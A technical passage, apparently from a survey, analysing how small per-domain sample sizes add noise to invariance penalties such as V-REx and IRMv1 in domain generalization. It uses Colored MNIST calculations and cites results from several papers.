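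A model that uses only shape can reduce these differences by making less confident predictions, but it can't remove them by changing features. If its output is a log-odds of plus or minus a, the losses for a correct and a wrong answer differ by exactly a, so σ² = 0.1875a². Halving a cuts the noise to a quarter.

With 1,024 domains, the shape model's expected objective is lowest at a confidence of about 56% when λ = 100 and 51% when λ = 1,000, instead of 75%. This shrinkage alone makes the model badly underconfident but doesn't change its answers, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

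### A model that can use both features

Accuracy suffers when the model can also put weight on colour. Take a linear predictor whose output, a log-odds, is a·s + b·c. Here s is +1 or −1 depending on which class the shape indicates, and c does the same for colour. If λ is large, both weights are small, and three approximations give the solution:

1. A small weight a on shape lowers the average loss by 0.25a, and a small weight b on colour lowers it by 0.35b. Colour helps more because it is more accurate on the pooled data.
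2. The expected penalty, before multiplying by λ, is a² · 0.1875/m + b² · (0.0025 + 0.125/m).
3. The best value of each weight is its benefit divided by 2λ times its penalty coefficient. Hence a = 0.25/(2λ · 0.1875/m) and b = 0.35/[2λ · (0.0025 + 0.125/m)].

The ratio of the weights does not depend on λ:

b/a = 105 / (m + 50).

When shape and colour disagree, the model follows whichever has the larger weight. The weights are equal at m = 55 samples per domain, which corresponds to about 909 domains. The model follows shape when m is larger than this and colour when it is smaller.

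| Domains | Samples per domain | Colour weight ÷ shape weight | Feature followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.004 | shape |
| 100 | 500 | 0.19 | shape |
| 512 | about 98 | 0.71 | shape |
| 1,024 | about 49 | 1.06 | colour |
| 2,000 | 25 | 1.40 | colour |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1.91 | colour |

The earlier result that noise never favours colour under the logarithmic loss does not apply here, because it compared two models with fixed confidence, and the colour model was the more confident. Here, training also sets the model's confidence. At equal weights, colour adds less sampling noise than shape, because it is wrong less often, and it also reduces the average loss more. Only the real variation between domains, the 0.0025, counts against colour, and in small domains it is too small to outweigh these advantages.

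Wang and colleagues describe the change more generally, covering both penalties that remove a feature at a finite λ and penalties that shrink its weight gradually but never quite to zero. In their basic model of gradual shrinkage, a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the sum of the loss's curvature and λ times the feature's sensitivity to the domain. The variance penalty acts on the linear predictor in this way.

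Shape has a true sensitivity of zero, so a penalty computed from the true risks would not shrink its weight. Sampling noise adds an apparent sensitivity proportional to 1/m, so the weights on shape and colour both shrink as λ grows. The model becomes almost a null predictor, and its remaining output may depend on either feature.

The standard-deviation penalty of Xie and colleagues makes the collapse to the null predictor complete. Near that predictor, the penalty grows in proportion to the weights, not their squares, so it can cancel the entire reduction in loss from a small step. With 1,024 domains and λ above about 6.4, no small change to the weights improves on the null predictor. With unlimited data, no value of λ has this effect, because a small weight on shape would lower the loss without adding any penalty.

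The linear calculation covers one simple type of model in the limit of large λ. At a moderate λ, the average loss still favours colour, so the switch happens at more than 55 samples per domain. The calculation also predicts that test accuracy drops suddenly from 75% to 10% once colour has the larger weight. A real network with such small outputs may not change so abruptly. Lin and colleagues measured a test accuracy of about 50% for REx with 1,024 domains, which looks more like the accuracy of a null predictor than that of either rule.

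In the same calculation, ERM on the pooled data gives colour 1.58 times the weight of shape. With a large λ and fewer than about 16 samples per domain, V-REx gives colour a larger relative weight than ERM does, so the model would depend more on the spurious feature than one trained without domain labels.

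## The same problem in gradient penalties and exact invariance constraints

Sampling noise inflates the IRMv1 penalty in the same way, even though IRMv1 does not compare risks between domains. The penalty for each domain is the squared slope of its risk with respect to a multiplier w on the model's output, measured at w = 1. Because the slope is squared, errors in estimating it do not cancel.

### The noise in the IRMv1 penalty

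Choose a model before drawing the samples, and let gᵢ be the slope of the loss on sample i at w = 1. The slope of the empirical risk in domain t is the average of m such values. It equals the true slope Gₜ plus an error with mean zero and variance v/m, where v is the variance of gᵢ within the domain. Squaring this sum and averaging over all possible samples removes the cross term and leaves

**E[(empirical slope)²] = Gₜ² + v/m.**

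If w is a vector, the slope becomes a gradient, and v becomes the sum of the variances of the gradient's components (the trace of its covariance matrix).

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape and colour, which makes both terms easy to calculate. If α is the share of samples whose label disagrees with shape, the invariant predictor under the logarithmic loss outputs log-odds of ±ln((1 − α)/α), with the sign set by shape. Since α is 0.25, the output is ±1.10, or 75% confidence.

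More generally, suppose a model's output is ±a, so that its confidence is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and its answers are right with probability q in domain t. Then gᵢ is −a(1 − p) for a right answer and ap for a wrong one, so

Gₜ = a(p − q) and v = a²q(1 − q).

| Predictor | a | Signal (average Gₜ²) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% confidence | 1.10 | 0 | 0.226/m |
| Colour, 85% confidence | 1.73 | 0.0075 | 0.376/m |
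| Null, 50% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V-REx has the same signal and noise for these three predictors, because the loss and gᵢ both change by exactly a between a right and a wrong answer. As before, when λ is above about 0.58m, the null predictor has a lower expected objective than this shape model, so the noise pushes the model towards ignoring its input.

V-REx and IRMv1 differ in how the model's confidence falls. Under V-REx, a shape model can reduce the noise by gradually lowering its confidence. Under IRMv1, an underconfident model has a nonzero true slope, so lowering the confidence a little adds to the penalty. With 49 images per domain, the best confidence for a shape model falls from 75% to about 73% as λ rises to 29, then drops abruptly to about 52%. The solution near 73% remains a local minimum if domains have more than about 28 images, so a training run that starts near it may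 stay there.

After the jump, a linear model that uses both features has small weights on colour and shape, in the same ratio as under V-REx. Its remaining output therefore follows colour when domains have fewer than about 55 images.

### Requiring exact invariance on samples

IRMv1 only penalises a non-zero slope, but the principle behind it requires one classifier to be exactly optimal in every domain. Kamath and colleagues point out that every correlation in a finite sample contains some noise, so very probably no predictor meets this requirement exactly. If the requirement covers only the multiplier w, however, the null predictor always meets it.

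They illustrate this with three domains, each written as (α, β), where β is the share of samples whose label disagrees with colour. With (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), the constrained method finds the predictor that uses shape. When they imitate sampling noise by changing the domains to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), the method returns the null predictor.

None of the changes is larger than 0.005, the standard error of the measured α in a domain of 7,500 samples. With 49 samples, the standard error is about twelve times as large.

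A third domain matters because each domain adds one equation that the predictor must satisfy. Predictors whose output changes sign when both features do have two free values, one for when shape and colour agree and one for when they disagree, so two slightly inconsistent equations can still have a non-zero solution. With the squared loss, a predictor that follows shape can satisfy the equations from the first two altered domains with an output of about 0.32 when the features agree and 0.48 when they disagree, instead of 0.5 in both cases. When the third domain is added, only the zero predictor satisfies all three equations.

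A dataset with 1,024 domains imposes 1,024 such equations. A neural network has far more parameters and may satisfy many of these equations, but only by fitting its particular training samples.

IRMv1 with a finite λ tolerates small inconsistencies. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, the original and altered domains give similar results at low λ. As λ increases, the altered domains abruptly start to give the null predictor, which matches the jump in the calculation above.

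The order in which λ and the amount of data grow therefore matters. If the data stay fixed while λ grows without limit, Kamath and colleagues expect IRMv1 to approach the exact constraint on the sample and lose the useful predictor. If the data grow first, with λ fixed, the objective approaches its value under the true distributions. Increasing λ at a suitable rate may then lead to the predictor that the exact constraint would select with unlimited data.

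The noise formula indicates that λ must grow more slowly than m for the noise to vanish. The shape model keeps its advantage over the null predictor only while λ is below about 0.58m. Collecting more domains of the same size increases the total amount of data but does not allow a larger λ.

IRMv1 can also fail however much data it has. Kamath and colleagues consider two training domains, with (α, β) equal to (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), under the squared loss and with known distributions. The constraint on the multiplier permits a predictor that uses both features and has a lower training loss than the one that uses only shape. When β rises to 0.9 at test, the two-feature predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape predictor. Adding training domains with β below 0.28 doesn't change the result. The constraint restricts only the overall scale of the output,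 which is a weaker condition than invariance. For the squared loss, this problem arises when α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, so it does not affect the standard Colored MNIST.

### Allowing some slack

One way to avoid an impossible constraint is to allow a small violation. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, minimise the average loss among models whose average squared slope is at most ε. For linear regression with spurious features, they prove that a total sample of more than

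(16L⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

is enough to bring the model's coefficients within √ε of the invariant predictor's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |H| is the number of candidate models, and L is the largest possible slope of the loss on a single sample. Halving ε requires four times as much data.

The number of samples per domain does not appear in the bound because Ahuja and colleagues multiply the slopes of two different samples from the same domain instead of using the plug-in penalty. The errors in the two slopes are independent, so the v/m term in the noise formula disappears. The measured plug-in penalty for the shape model in Colored MNIST would be about 0.226/m. A slack of 0.005 would typically exclude this model if domains had fewer than about 45 images each, regardless of the total number of images.

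The theory requires diverse domains, which sets a minimum on their number. With d input variables, the linear result needs more than 2d − 1 domains that differ in suitable ways. If the label depends on a polynomial of degree k, the required number grows in proportion to dᵏ. Extra domains help here by ruling out spurious solutions, and they add no bias because the estimator is unbiased.

Any given set of domains fails the diversity condition once ε is small enough, so the theorem does not show that the error can go to zero with those domains. The condition sets a fixed minimum for how much the domains must differ in every direction of the input space, for all coefficient errors larger than √ε. But label noise is uncorrelated with the invariant features, so in the direction of the invariant predictor the measured difference shrinks in proportion to ε.

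Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks on different amounts of Colored MNIST data, always with two training domains.

| Total samples | ERM test error | IRM test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% |

IRM gained almost nothing over ERM with 5,000 samples or fewer. An error near 77% means the network followed colour instead of ignoring its input. Memorisation is a likely cause, since it lowers IRM's penalty as well as V-REx's.

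The result for 60,000 samples is better than expected from the calculation for fixed predictors. The researchers chose λ from values between 10,000 and 100,000. With 30,000 images per domain, the null predictor has the lower expected objective when λ is above about 17,000, yet the network mostly relied on shape. With only two domains, a model can adjust its outputs until both measured slopes are close to zero. Training may also have stopped at a local minimum. The calculation therefore underestimates performance with a few large domains, but adjusting the outputs becomes harder with more domains because each one adds another slope that must be close to zero.

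### Error bounds that depend on domain size

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, give bounds for a plug-in gradient penalty. Their method, EILLS, fits a linear regression to data from several domains. Within each domain, EILLS averages the product of the prediction error and each variable the model uses, then penalises the square of each average. If the model has the right coefficients and uses only the true variables, the expected product is zero in every domain.

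For T domains of m samples and d variables, the error in the coefficients is at most of the order of

√(d/(mT)) + d/m,

provided that the domains differ enough and the true coefficients are not too small. The first term is the usual error of a regression on all mT samples. The second depends only on the size of each domain. The theorem also requires m to be at least about d + log T, so the minimum domain size rises slowly with the number of domains.

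Suppose there are 10 variables and 100 samples per domain, and ignore the constants. With 10 domains, both terms are 0.1. With 1,000 domains, the first falls to 0.01 while the second stays at 0.1. Adding domains of the same size therefore stops improving the bound once T is well above m/d.

If the total n is fixed instead, the first term stays constant as the data are split into more domains, while the second, dT/n, grows with T. The two are equal when T = √(n/d), which is about 71 domains for 50,000 samples and 10 variables. This setting therefore has a threshold of order √n, like the one Lin and colleagues propose for V-REx. Above the threshold, the second term dominates an upper bound on the error, but the method does not necessarily start to select spurious variables there.

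The bias of the EILLS penalty is of order 1/m, but the bound on the squared coefficient error contains only a term of order 1/m² when d is fixed. Fan and colleagues obtain this better result by comparing the penalty of the fitted model with the penalty of the true coefficients. Noise common to both penalties cancels, as it does when V-REx compares two models with equal loss variance.

Excluding a weak spurious variable takes more data than estimating the coefficients accurately. If the variable's correlation with the noise in the label is of size r, the number of samples per domain has to be well above

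(d/r) · (1/(rT) + 1).

With d = 10 and r = 0.1, this expression is 600 for two domains and approaches 100 as T grows. Adding domains reduces the required size of each one, but not below about d/r.

In a simulation by Fan and colleagues with 12 variables and two domains of 300 samples, EILLS kept all three true variables, one irrelevant variable and no spurious ones when the penalty weight was between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000, it selected a model with only one of the true variables. Each variable in the model adds sampling noise to the penalty, so increasing the weight too far can remove useful variables before it reduces the model to the null predictor.

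### Gradient matching and worst-domain loss

Gradient-matching methods penalise differences between domains in the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. If the penalty is the variance of these gradients, the expected noise is again the trace of the gradient's covariance matrix divided by m. Unlike in IRMv1, the null predictor has noise too, because the loss still has a gradient with respect to its weights. The table shows the result for the same three predictors in a linear model with one weight for shape and one for colour.

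| Predictor | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% confidence | 0.0014 | 0.305/m |
| Colour, 85% confidence | 0.0028 | 0.236/m |
| Null | 0.0025 | 0.313/m |

The shape model has a positive signal because adding colour would reduce its loss more in one domain than in the other. It still has the lowest penalty with unlimited data. With fewer than about 49 images per domain, the colour model has the lowest expected penalty, so here the noise favours the spurious feature instead of the null predictor. In a neural network, the trace includes a term for every weight in the penalty, so even weights whose gradients don't differ between domains add noise.

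The bias in worst-domain loss comes from taking the maximum of many noisy estimates, not from squared error. It grows slowly with the number of domains and is roughly proportional to σ/√m, so halving it takes four times as many samples per domain, compared with twice as many for a variance penalty.

In the earlier example of 1,024 domains, the shape model's worst measured error rate is around 0.45. Minimising the logarithmic loss in that domain gives a confidence of 55%, although 75% would be right for every domain. With 2,000 domains of 25 images, shape would by chance disagree with more than half of the labels in about seven domains. The null predictor then has the lowest worst-domain loss of all models that use only shape.

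This objective would fail on Colored MNIST even with unlimited data. Colour has an error rate of at most 0.20 in the original training domains, compared with 0.25 for shape, so minimising the worst error rate favours colour.

### Batches with less than one sample per domain

Small training batches also add noise, because m counts only the samples in the batch. Ahuja and colleagues used batches of 512 images. A random batch of that size has about 256 images per domain if there are two equal domains, but would average only half an image per domain if there were 1,024.

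About 61% of the domains would then be missing from a given batch, 30% would have one image, and 9% would have two or more. If the program averages the IRMv1 penalty over the domains present, the expected noise for the shape model is about 0.199, which is 43 times the value for complete domains of 49 images. At any λ above about 0.7, the null predictor would have a lower expected objective than the shape model with 75% confidence.

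As with V-REx, a domain with a single image gives the penalty no information about differences between domains. If all 120,084 scaffolds in the WILDS molecule data were equally common, a random batch of 512 molecules would contain only about one pair with the same scaffold, so almost every scaffold in the batch would have a single molecule.

Averaging over many training steps cancels most of the fluctuation between batches but none of the bias. Drawing each batch from fewer domains helps. Using ten complete domains of 49 images each keeps the batch size close to 512 and reduces the shape model's noise from 0.199 to 0.0046. No way of forming batches can reduce the plug-in penalty's noise further, because each domain has only 49 images.

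## Why using only a few large domains is not a full answer

Grouping the data into a few large domains reduces the noise in a plug-in penalty, but it also leaves fewer domains to compare. Fan and colleagues note that no method can identify the invariant variables from a single domain. With two or three domains, a spurious feature may look invariant because its relationship to the outcome happens to be similar in all of them. Wu and colleagues observe that having fewer domains tends to leave more sets of features that pass as invariant.

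### A spurious combination that two domains leave undetected

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model sees three features. Each feature equals the label times a strength, plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The invariant feature has strength 1 in every domain. The strengths of the two spurious features, A and B, vary across domains.

| Domain | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of A + B |
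|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second training domain | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Test domain | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Alone, A predicts the label with 93% accuracy in the first training domain and 69% in the second, and B's accuracies are the reverse. An invariance penalty would therefore detect that either one is unstable. But the sum A + B has the same strength and noise in both domains, so its relation to the label looks perfectly stable.

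A model that adds all three features and predicts from the sign of the total is 96% accurate in both training domains, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. With the right scaling, its V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are both zero and its average loss is lower than the invariant predictor's, so no value of λ selects the invariant predictor. More samples from the same two domains would not help. In the test domain, the three-feature model's accuracy falls to 28%.

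A third training domain reveals the problem if the strengths of A and B there do not add up to 2, because then no combination of A and B has the same relation to the label in all three domains.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for linear models of this kind. Let dₛ be the number of spurious dimensions. With unlimited samples in each domain, and barring special coincidences, the IRM objective selects the invariant predictor if and only if

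**T > dₛ.**

Each domain imposes one equation on the weights of a spurious combination, and dₛ weights can satisfy up to dₛ independent equations. The earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues gave a sufficient number of domains but did not establish what happens with fewer. V-REx fails in the same way when the spurious features are equally noisy in every domain, as in the example.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With fewer than six training domains, IRM performed about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the researchers reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six, IRM came close to the invariant predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally succeeded, perhaps because only one bad solution remains and the optimiser can miss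 it. The researchers had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully because training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

For models that can compute any function, counting equations does not show how many domains are enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on inputs near the training data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, but in a domain moderately far from the training domains it behaves like ERM. A neural network may therefore need more than the minimum of dₛ + 1 domains, because the domains may have to cover the whole range of spurious variation.

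### Structure and diversity

Other methods and assumptions can lower this minimum. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compares the average features of each class across domains. With k classes, each additional domain supplies k comparisons instead of one, so the minimum falls to dₛ/k, rounded up, plus 1. For 300 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, that is 31 domains instead of 301. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) makes a different assumption about how the covariances of the spurious features vary. Under that assumption, its method needs a number of domains that grows only with the logarithm of dₛ, while ERM and IRM still fail with so few domains.

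The domains also have to differ enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated training domains whose settings move closer together, from 0.2 and 2 to 0.2 and 0.6. The closer the settings are, the more invariant the spurious features look within the training set.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity by how far the average spurious features move between domains. In their simulations, the methods correctly selected 20% of the invariant features when this separation was 0.1, and 100% when it was 0.6. The standard set-up had 16 spurious features and only four domains, fewer than the 17 that the linear rule requires. The methods could succeed with so few domains because they chose among individual features and did not have to rule out every weighted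 combination.

Having too few domains also hurt performance in an image experiment. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a version of Colored MNIST with rotated digits. They kept the total training data fixed, varied the number of domains from 3 to 17, and tested on a domain where colour carries no information about the label. CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, scored 51% with three or five domains, 68% with seven and 72% with nine.

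Accuracy then fell to 69% with 17 domains. Under the strongest penalty, it fell from a peak of 68% to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalty removing useful information when it enforces invariance across too many different domains. Sampling noise may also contribute, because each domain's share of the data shrinks as the number of domains rises. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

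### The domain shattering dimension

The results so far concern recovering the invariant features. A less demanding goal is a model that performs acceptably in nearly all new domains, whichever features it uses. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many domains a learner has to see to reach this goal, assuming that training and future domains are drawn at random from the same population.

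Their answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. Its definition uses an error limit, say 30%, and a margin, say 5 percentage points. A class of models shatters a set of hospitals if, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some model in the class has an error below 25% in every hospital of the first group and above 30% in every hospital of the second. Shattering two hospitals takes four models: one that works in both, one that works in neither, and one for each hospital alone. The domain shattering dimension, G, is the size of the largest set of domains that the class can shatter. Within a shattered set, a model's good results in some hospitals guarantee nothing about its results in the others.

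Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which the error exceeds the limit is at most of the order of

(G · log²T + log(1/δ)) / T.

The guarantee assumes that the learner picks the model with the lowest worst-domain error, and that some model in the class has an error below the limit by a margin in every domain. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a class with G = 10 needs about 200 domains to keep the share of bad domains to 5%. A lower bound matches this result up to a factor of log²T, though it uses a slightly stricter error limit and adds a few domains to the population.

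G depends on the domains as well as the models. If every model has nearly the same error in all hospitals, G is at most 1 and a single hospital can be enough, however complex the models are. In general, G is at most on the order of d · log(1/margin), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of models can label in every possible way. Any class that can be learned from one domain in the usual sense can therefore also be trained to generalise across domains.

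Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*. They study predictors that return a set of possible labels, and count a domain as a success if the set contains the true label often enough. For linear predictors with at least two input variables and no restriction on the domains, they prove that no finite number of training domains guarantees that the success rate carries over to new ones. But their split between success and failure has no margin, and the bound on G also grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. The number of domains needed is finite, and grows in proportion to the number of input variables, if the features in each class follow normal distributions whose covariance matrices differ between domains only in scale.

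The learner studied by Dwork and colleagues needs large domains as well as many of them. It requires an accurate error estimate for every model in every training domain, and they show that on the order of

(d + log(T/δ)) / ε²

samples per domain are enough for an accuracy of ε. With d = 10, 200 domains, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 7,300 samples per domain before the constant. The requirement rises slowly with T, because with more domains it is more likely that at least one estimate is far off.

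The guarantee also does not exclude spurious features. If all future versions of Colored MNIST had between 80% and 90% colour agreement, a model that follows colour would have at most 20% error, compared with 25% for a model that follows shape. The guarantee covers a domain with 10% colour agreement only if such domains are common enough in the population to appear in training.

### How many samples average-loss training needs

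Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers ERM. The result is a minimum number of samples per domain of the form

m ≥ A/T + B.

A grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the average excess loss allowed on the training data, relative to the best possible classifier for each domain. B grows with the VC dimension and with 1/ε. The required domain size therefore falls as the number of domains rises, but never below B.

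With Zheng's illustrative constants and ε = 0.1, A is 921 and B is 50. The simple formula drops a positive term from a longer expression, so the larger values from the full expression are needed to keep Zheng's bound below ε.

| Domains | Samples per domain, simple formula | Samples per domain, full expression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 511 | 1,019 |
| 10 | 142 | 275 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 61 |
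| 10,000 | 50 | 53 |

Both columns approach the same floor of 50, but the full expression does so more slowly. Near the floor, its excess over 50 shrinks with the square root of T.

Zheng proves an upper bound on the excess loss, and the floor of 50 samples per domain is the size that brings this bound down to ε. With smaller domains, the bound is above ε, but the actual excess loss may still be below ε, so the floor does not show that ERM fails there. Proving that it must fail would require a lower bound on the excess loss, and the paper has neither a lower bound nor experiments.

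The floor may also be an artifact of the proof, which first fits a separate classifier in each domain. Each of these needs enough samples from its own domain, however many other domains there are, whereas ERM fits one classifier to all the data. The proof then assumes that the shared classifier fits the training data at least as well as the separate ones do. The reverse is generally true, because each separate classifier is the best fit to its own domain. The assumption holds only if one classifier is the best fit in every domain.

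Zheng gives another bound that has no floor. For a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the average empirical risk exceeds the average true risk by at most

√(ln(1/δ) / (2mT))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the total number of samples, mT, appears. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.7 percentage points, whether the images form 2 domains or 50,000. Zheng considers this bound a poor guide to domain size because it allows a single sample per domain. For ERM, however, a single sample per domain is no problem.

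### Errors cancel in an average but not after squaring

Suppose a model's true error rate is 25% in each of two domains, but the measured rates are 31% and 19%. The measured rates still average 25% because the deviations of +6 and −6 points cancel. Squaring makes both deviations positive, so their mean square is 0.0036 even though the true rates are the same.

With T domains of m samples each, the average of the squared estimation errors has an expected value of σ²/m, which is the noise in the variance penalty. The square of the average estimation error has an expected value of σ²/(mT) = σ²/n, which is T times smaller and does not depend on how the data are split. For the shape model on 50,000 images, the standard error of the average error rate is 0.19 percentage points for any number of domains.

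ERM doesn't need to estimate the model's loss in each domain, so small domains don't harm it. It estimates the average loss precisely, but that loss is lower for a model that uses colour than for one that uses shape. ERM's tolerance of small domains is useful only when a model that generalises already has the lowest average loss.

The noise from squaring is a property of the plug-in estimator, so it does not set a limit on what the data can reveal. Zhou and colleagues prove an actual lower bound for recovering the invariant features, under the assumption that the data are normally distributed and the domains vary in every spurious direction. If there are k invariant dimensions out of d and the separation between domains is γ, the critical number of samples per domain is proportional to

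k(d − k) / (Tγ²).

Every estimator has a substantial worst-case error when the sample size per domain is well below this size, while some estimator succeeds when it is well above. Multiplying this size by the number of domains, T, gives a critical total sample size that does not depend on T. Halving the separation quadruples that total.

The estimator that succeeds may be too slow to use. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data, but where no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

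### A worked budget

For a linear model trained with V-REx, the two requirements can be combined into a range for T. Detecting every spurious combination requires T to be at least dₛ + 1. Keeping the noise σ²/m below a fraction r of the signal τ² requires m to be at least σ²/(rτ²), where r = 1 is the break-even point. Since m = n/T,

**dₛ + 1 ≤ T ≤ r · nτ²/σ².**

Here τ² should describe the spurious combination that varies least between domains, because it is the hardest to detect. The table uses σ² = 0.1875, as for the shape model, and a noise limit of one third of the signal.

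| Total samples | Spurious dimensions | τ² | Fewest domains | Most domains | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 | 0.0025 | 21 | 222 | 21 to 222 |
| 50,000 | 300 | 0.0025 | 301 | 222 | none |
| 50,000 | 20 | 0.0001 | 21 | 8 | none |
| 500,000 | 20 | 0.0001 | 21 | 88 | 21 to 88 |

In the second row, any grouping with enough domains leaves too few samples in each. In the third row, the risks deviate by only 1 percentage point, so each domain needs 5,625 samples, and there is only enough data for eight such domains. In the last row, ten times more data solves that problem.

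Only domains with different distributions count toward the minimum. A random split of Colored MNIST into 222 parts would stay within the upper limit but still count as only two domains. Two domains are enough to detect colour, which is a single spurious dimension, but they could not expose the combination of A and B in the earlier example.

The same calculation can help choose time intervals for the 43,200 Alipay server records. If σ² = 0.09 as before, and spurious features shift the model's error rate by about 2 points between intervals (τ² = 0.0004), each domain needs 675 records, which allows at most 64 domains. Grouping by half-hour gives 48 domains of 900 records and can rule out up to 47 spurious dimensions, if the intervals differ in enough ways. Grouping by minute would make the noise 7.5 times the signal.

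Going only just above the minimum is risky, because some spurious combination will then vary very little between the training domains. Suppose the strengths of the spurious features vary at random and equally in every direction. A standard result on random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law, puts the variance of the least variable combination at roughly

(1 − √(dₛ/T))²

times the typical variance. This factor is close to zero when T is near dₛ, and rises to a quarter when T = 4dₛ. More domains increase this smallest signal but also increase the noise, and for a fixed total n the ratio of signal to noise is highest at T = 4dₛ.

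In the first row of the table, where dₛ is 20, the best choice would be about 80 domains of 625 samples each. If 0.0025 is the typical variance instead of the smallest, the least variable combination has a signal of about 0.0006, and the noise is half the signal, at 0.0003. Reducing the noise to a third of the signal would take about 72,000 samples in total. The simple formula, which treats 0.0025 as the smallest variance, gives a minimum of 4,725 samples.

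## Controlled experiments that split the same data into more domains

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of domain size by randomly splitting Colored MNIST, as described earlier, into 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024 domains. For the finest split, they gave each image from one original domain a random time index between 1 and 512, and each image from the other a random index between 513 and 1,024. The relation between colour and label therefore changes only once, at the midpoint.

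This design isolates estimation noise well. The images, the labels, τ² and σ² are the same in every run, and ERM gives the same result for any split. Only the number of images used for each domain's estimate changes, from 25,000 to about 49, so any fall in accuracy must come from the smaller domains or from training settings that no longer suit them.

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports test accuracies of 67.5% for IRMv1 and 69.1% for REx with the two original domains. Both accuracies fell as the number of domains rose, and were close to 50% with 1,024. Seven other existing methods also did poorly with 1,024 domains.

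| Method | Approach | Test accuracy, 1,024 domains |
|---|---|---|
| BIRM | IRM with a distribution over classifiers | 47.2% |
| IGA | matches gradients between domains | 48.7% |
| IRMv1 | penalises the slope of each domain's risk | 50.4% |
| REx | penalises the variance of the risks | 51.7% |
| SIRM | IRM on a sparse network | 52.2% |
| IRMx | combines the IRMv1 and REx penalties | 52.4% |
| IB-IRM | IRM with a limit on the information in the features | 55.3% |
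| InvRat-EC | trains extra networks to detect violations of invariance | 57.3% |
| IRM Games | treats the domains as players in a game | 58.3% |
| CIL | predicts the time index from the features | 67.2% |

Continuous invariance learning (CIL), the method Lin and colleagues propose, reaches 67.2%, which suggests that the data still contain enough information to reject colour after the split. But CIL treats the domain index as a number, so it can exploit the similarity between neighbouring domains, while the other methods receive 1,024 unordered labels. Someone who knew about the midpoint could merge the domains in each half and recover the easy two-domain problem.

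The table has no standard deviations, so its ranking of the existing methods is weak evidence of which is better. In a similar series of experiments with 1,000 domains, the standard deviation of IRMv1's results over five runs was 2.7 points in one setting and 15.1 in another.

### What an accuracy of 50% means

A model that ignores the image scores 50% on Colored MNIST, and a test accuracy far below that means that the model follows colour.

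An accuracy of 50% doesn't have to mean guessing, however. Suppose a model follows shape in a share f of the images where shape and colour disagree, and follows colour in the rest. From the way Colored MNIST is built, its accuracy in percent is

training: 85 − 10f, and test: 10 + 65f.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 75% | 75% |
| Follows colour | 85% | 10% |
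| Follows shape in 62% of disagreements | 79% | 50% |
| Follows shape in 50% of disagreements | 80% | 42.5% |
| Ignores the image | 50% | 50% |

Averaging over training runs can produce the same figures. If 62% of runs end with a model that follows shape and the rest with one that follows colour, the mean test accuracy is again 50%. These models would differ from a null predictor in training accuracy, but Lin and colleagues report only test accuracy for the runs with 1,024 domains.

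Testing on more domains would also distinguish a null predictor from the model that follows shape in 62% of disagreements. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) uses 19 test domains, where the spurious correlation's strength ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, and reports the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst. A null predictor would have a gap of zero, while the model that follows shape would score about 48% in one extreme domain and 83% in the other.

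The calculated thresholds are consistent with both interpretations. With 49 images per domain, the null predictor beats the shape model at any λ above about 28. The linear model with a large λ is almost exactly at the point where it switches features, so small differences between runs could decide which feature it uses.

### Colored MNIST with a drifting colour relation

In a separate series, Lin and colleagues varied the colour relation over 1,000 time steps, either linearly or as a sine wave, and grouped the steps into 2 to 1,000 domains. The figures below are training accuracy followed by test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

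| Domains | IRMv1, linear | REx, linear | REx, sine |
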